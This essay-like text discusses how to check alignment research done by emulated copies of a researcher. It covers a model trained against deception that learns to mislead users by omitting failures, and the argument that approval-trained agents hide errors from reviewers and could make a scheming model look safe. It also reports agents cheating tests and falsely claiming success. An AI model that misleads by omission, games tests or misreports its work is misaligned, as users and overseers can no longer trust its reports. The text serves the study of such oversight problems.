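Suppose an emulated Joan reports that a new training method removes deception. Her testers give a model office tasks, rig them to fail partway, and have the model write to the user about how the work went. A grader compares each message with the log and marks it deceptive if it contains a false statement. Joan makes five claims:

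- After training, the share of messages marked deceptive fell from 24% to 3%.
- If the grader marks at least 80% of the messages that contain a false statement, at most 3.75% of messages after training contain one.
- The method will work on a model a hundred times larger.
- The benchmark measures deception, so the method removes deception.
- Deception in such messages was the right problem to work on.

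The model has learned to leave out failures. It lists the steps that worked but not the one that didn't, so the user thinks the job is finished even though every sentence is true.

AI review comes first because it is cheap. Two unrelated models check the report, and one flags that the abstract gives 2% where a table gives 3%. Joan's copies can correct the error themselves.

Next, an outsider spends a few hours on the definitions. The laboratory chooses an accountant who audits company reports, because auditors know how people mislead without lying. She reads the grader's rule and asks whether a message could mislead the user without containing a false sentence. Testers could show the messages to readers who haven't seen the log and ask them whether the task succeeded. She decides in advance that the share of misled readers must fall by at least half. If the share starts at about 24%, roughly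 160 messages from each version of the model are enough to detect a fall to 12%.

An outside team then reruns Joan's test on new tasks and runs the auditor's test on them too. Joan's test gives 23% before training and 4% after, close to her own figures, so her measured result holds up. But in the auditor's test, the messages mislead readers 25% of the time before training and 24% after, so her interpretation of that result does not hold.

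A proof checker accepts the theorem. The auditor confirms that the formal statement is about messages with false statements and doesn't mention deception. The theorem's premise about the grader still has to be tested by experiment. People insert false statements into a few hundred messages and count how many the grader marks.

Testing the claim about larger models would cost more than everything else combined. The method doesn't do what the laboratory wanted even on the small model, so there is little reason to pay for that test, and the claim is recorded as untested. Outside reviewers should have assessed the choice of question before the project began, when changing it was free. They can still advise on the next project, and the auditor's result is a good reason to study omissions.

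The order of the checks mostly affects the cost. Suppose a report goes back to its author as soon as it fails one check. Check A costs *c* and fails the report with probability *p*, while check B costs *d* and fails it with probability *q*. If the two outcomes are independent, running A first costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*d* on average and running B first costs *d* + (1 − *q*)*c*. Starting with A is therefore cheaper when *c*/*p* is smaller than *d*/*q*. An AI review that costs $180 and sends back 30% of reports has a ratio of $600. A $100,000 run on a large model has a ratio of $200,000 even if half of all reports fail it, so the run should come last.

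### When another check is worth its cost

A further check is worth paying for if

chance that an error remains × share of such errors it would catch × harm avoided > cost.

The second factor is the share of errors missed by earlier checks that the next check would catch, which can differ a lot from the share it catches of all errors. In the invented example used to explain the joint miss rate, a copy of Joan caught 73% of all errors and the better outside check caught 66%. But of the errors that a first copy had missed, a second copy would catch only 30%, and the outside check 81%.

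Suppose that after one copy has read a draft, there is a 10% chance that its main conclusion is wrong, and that a $200,000 project depends on that conclusion. The outside check is worth 0.10 × 0.81 × $200,000, or about $16,000, and a second copy is worth about $6,000. At $2,250, the outside check is clearly worth buying. It leaves about a 2% chance that the conclusion is wrong. A further review that would catch half of the remaining errors is worth about $2,000, so if it also costs $2,250, the laboratory should not buy it.

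An objection prevents less harm if copies of Joan can dismiss it. False alarms also count against a check, because they take up people's time and delay sound work.

The chance that an error remains is the hardest factor to estimate. Errors seeded by people outside Joan's school give a better estimate than errors seeded by her copies would.

When a mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous AI system, the potential harm is so large that almost any check is worthwhile under the rule. The laboratory will then run out of reviewers before it runs out of worthwhile checks. It can still use the rule to rank the checks, by dividing the expected benefit of each by the reviewer hours it takes. Checks on claims that many later papers depend on will rank near the top.

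### Estimating how many errors nobody found

Seeded errors show how often a check misses planted mistakes. To estimate how many real mistakes remain in a batch of papers, one can adapt a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one check finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 are common to both. The second check found half of the first check's 40. If it finds errors independently of the first, it should also have found about half of all errors, and since it found 30, there are about 60:

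estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the checks found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the true figure could be anywhere from almost none to about 20 through chance alone.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of errors that the two checks find on average, and let *v* be the covariance between their chances of finding a given error. In a large batch,

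estimated total = true total × *ab* / (*ab* + *v*).

The estimate is too low whenever the covariance is positive. If drafts by emulated Joans contain 1,000 errors and the miss rates are those in the earlier example, two copies of Joan each find 730 errors, 649 of them in common, so the estimated total is 821. Together they have found 811, which would leave 10, but 189 remain. If the checkers are instead a copy of Joan and the better outside check, they find 949 errors between them and the estimated total is about 1,093. That overestimates the number remaining as 144 instead of 51, which is safer than underestimating it.

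The same thing happens with unrelated AI reviewers. In the astrophysics test by Zubeldia and colleagues, two of the best systems together missed about 17 or 18 of every 100 planted errors. An estimate based on the overlap between their findings would have been about 5.

Software engineers have used the method since the 1990s to decide whether a document needs another inspection after several people have separately listed its defects. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions of the method on data from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute the shortfall to software inspections not fully meeting the method's assumptions.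 They found that a correction based on experience improved the estimates. A laboratory could calibrate its own correction with seeded errors.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most of the software studies evaluated the models, and that most of those recommended one that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. With *k* inspectors, the simplest form of that model estimates the total as the number of defects found plus (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one inspector found. In the first example, 30 of the 50 errors turned up only once, so the estimated total is 65. For the two copies of Joan, the estimated total is 892, which implies 81 remaining errors. That is much closer to the true number than 10, but still less than half of it.

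Ahrefors and colleagues wrote that there was little experience of using these estimates in practice. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) also pointed out that earlier evaluations had relied on documents with a known number of defects. They considered it essential to test the models on naturally occurring defects before using them in real development.

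No formula can estimate how many errors there are of a kind that every check is almost certain to miss, because those errors don't show up in the counts. A laboratory should therefore check more when the estimate is high, but shouldn't be much reassured when it is low. If Joan's copies are the ones who confirm reported errors, the errors in her blind spot will also be missing from the data.

### The person's own past mistakes

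The real Joan will have published some mistakes that she later corrected or that others pointed out. These make good test cases because they are real errors made by the person who was emulated. The laboratory can give the uncorrected version of each paper to her copies and to the outside checks, and count how many of the mistakes each finds. It should also include papers with comparable mistakes by other researchers. If the copies find 70% of other people's mistakes but only 20% of hers, the laboratory has direct evidence of a blind spot.

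The test only works if whoever takes it hasn't seen the correction. Joan's complete record includes her erratum, so the laboratory needs a copy trained only on what she wrote before it. AI reviewers may also have read the correction or a blog post about it.

Her reactions to criticism may be even more useful than the mistakes. An error she defended for three years against sound objections was probably in her blind spot, unlike one she corrected by herself within a week. The laboratory can check whether her copies reject the same objections, which would also test the imitation better than comparing writing styles.

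A test based on past mistakes leaves out the ones nobody has noticed. Living critics often found the others, so the test will make living critics look better than they are. The real Joan may also have learned from her old mistakes and acquired new habits since. Few researchers have a long list of published errors, so the results will be imprecise. If an outside check finds 9 of 12, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%.

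Planting deliberate errors can supplement the record. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about a paper on this subject, proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty outputs without telling them, to see whether they notice. If they miss fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to find subtle ones. Its author now thinks that this plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though something similar might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team has an AI model hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them using AI agents. They also suggest tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert can't, so that the expert's verdict shows whether a review method helps the non-expert.

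### Selection by repeated tries

Suppose a check passes a wrong claim 5% of the time. If copies of Joan submit twenty independent versions of the claim, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With a hundred versions it is over 99%. This can happen without anyone cheating, if twenty copies each try a slightly different training setup and the nineteen whose results fail don't write them up.

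Repeated tries can greatly increase the share of false claims in the laboratory's library. Suppose the copies investigate 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and a true claim passes 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. With one try each, 80 true and 45 false claims pass, so 36% of the accepted claims are false. With twenty tries each, nearly all of the 100 true claims pass, along with about 577 false ones, and the false share rises to 85%.

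The best remedy is to repeat the check with new data on each version that passes. A wrong version then has a 0.25% chance of passing twice, and the chance that any of the twenty does so is about 5%. An outsider can tell from a log of the failed attempts when a repeat is necessary.

Repeating a check helps only if the work passed the first time by luck. If the grader gives hedged work higher scores, the twenty tries aren't independent, and all of them may pass every time.

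### Errors where reviewers do not look

Repeated attempts to pass a check favour whatever the check misses, and training an AI agent for approval does so more thoroughly. Bowkis and colleagues make this point as part of their argument that automated alignment research could convince everyone that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. The agents they have in mind help to assess the next generation of agents. This assessment produces an estimated probability that the new model isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

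Researchers have to judge this from substitutes such as honesty tests, and Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically flawed on such questions. An agent trained on human approval will learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors will mostly be ones they miss.

Suppose a batch of papers contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80, and training then removes 75 of those 80. The papers have improved, but reviewers will notice only 5 of the 25 remaining errors. Their miss rate has risen from 20% to 80%, so a rate measured before the training would now be far too low.

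The other half of the argument is about how people combine results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming, which all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper would come out favourably 80% of the time if the model is safe and 40% of the time if it is scheming. Ten favourable papers then favour safety by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers would come out favourably 80% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The ten papers then favour safety by only about 5 to 1. Someone who started at 50% should still think there is a 17% chance that the model is scheming, instead of 0.1%. Further papers that use the same theory cannot raise the ratio above 5 to 1, even if none of them contains a mistake.

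Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal that they depend on one another, because a group can be dependent in ways that no pair shows. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this couldn't happen would fail at once. Bowkis and colleagues note that basing the assessment on a few key papers instead would require trusting whoever selects them.

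In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes. Here the first clear sign could be a dangerous system that is already in use.

Not all of this applies to an emulated Joan. A faithful imitation learns to predict what she would write, and nobody trains it to win approval. The recent agents that Bowkis and colleagues cite behave very differently from a careful researcher. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. Joan wouldn't do these things, so a faithful copy wouldn't either. It also shouldn't make the inhuman mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues expect from AI agents, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Its arguments should at least be ones a person could have written.

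These advantages are easily lost. Further training the copies on reviewers' ratings brings back the pressure to win approval, and so does running a thousand copies and keeping the drafts reviewers like best. An imperfect imitation may also make some of the underlying model's odd mistakes.

The concerns about volume and shared assumptions apply fully here, and probably more strongly than to a mixed group of agents, because every paper comes from the same person's judgement. If a copy of Joan also designs the benchmark, all later work that relies on it inherits its flaws. The laboratory should therefore list the assumptions behind each paper and send the most widely shared ones to outsiders. Ten reviewers are better used examining one assumption behind a hundred papers than examining one paper each.

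Bowkis and colleagues mostly reason from how agents are trained and don't measure how much more often reviewers miss errors in automated research than in human research. The point about shared assumptions doesn't depend on that comparison.

### Starting with the research that is easy to check

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He proposes that laboratories first automate the alignment research that experiments and formal methods can check, and then use it to improve how they check conceptual research. He expects conceptual research to be necessary eventually, but he is cautiously optimistic that automating alignment research at the level of top human experts won't first require major conceptual advances.

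Automated experimenters could test many ways of helping people judge work they don't fully understand. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people spot them. They could also use forecasts, because a model trained only on data from before a certain date can predict later events that have already happened.

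Carlsmith also suggests studying how a model's behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. If people can judge problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Its results there give some evidence about how it would do on the third. He mentions that this sort of testing might show whether to trust an imitation of a top researcher on work that people can't judge. A laboratory could compare the verdicts of Joan's copies with her own on papers she had assessed privately, though even a perfect match would show only that the copies are faithful.

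A critic of the proposal objects that ordinary science already depends on conceptual judgement, and gives an example from neuroscience. Some sources report that certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take about 1 millisecond to be reabsorbed, while others report about 10. The critic thinks the shorter figure actually measures how long the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between the cells. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. Somebody has to suspect that one experiment doesn't measure what the experimenters think it measures, and the critic expects the same problem in some alignment research that Carlsmith counts as empirical.

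Carlsmith replies that he classifies research by how people can check it rather than by the kind of thinking it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Likewise, once somebody suggests that the chemical merely drifts away, neuroscientists can probably design an experiment to test that.

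The critic answers that this works when an AI system points out something missing, because people can then check it. If the system reports that nothing is missing, people can't confirm it. Carlsmith accepts that getting such suggestions from an AI system may be difficult, but he sees the same difficulty in other fields. A company that asks a model for a better design can test the designs it receives, but not whether the model overlooked a better one. Businesses will therefore have strong reasons to solve the problem, and he sees no reason why alignment should be harder in this respect, at least if the AI systems aren't scheming.

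That reply is reasonable for AI models in general but less convincing for an emulated Joan. Commercial pressure might produce models that are better at detecting what a paper lacks, but a copy of Joan that became better at this than she is would no longer be a faithful copy. The laboratory has to get the missing suggestions from outside, and it can use Carlsmith's kind of experiment to find out who supplies them. Outsiders could remove a crucial consideration from each of a hundred sound papers and count how often her copies, other AI models and living reviewers identify the omission.
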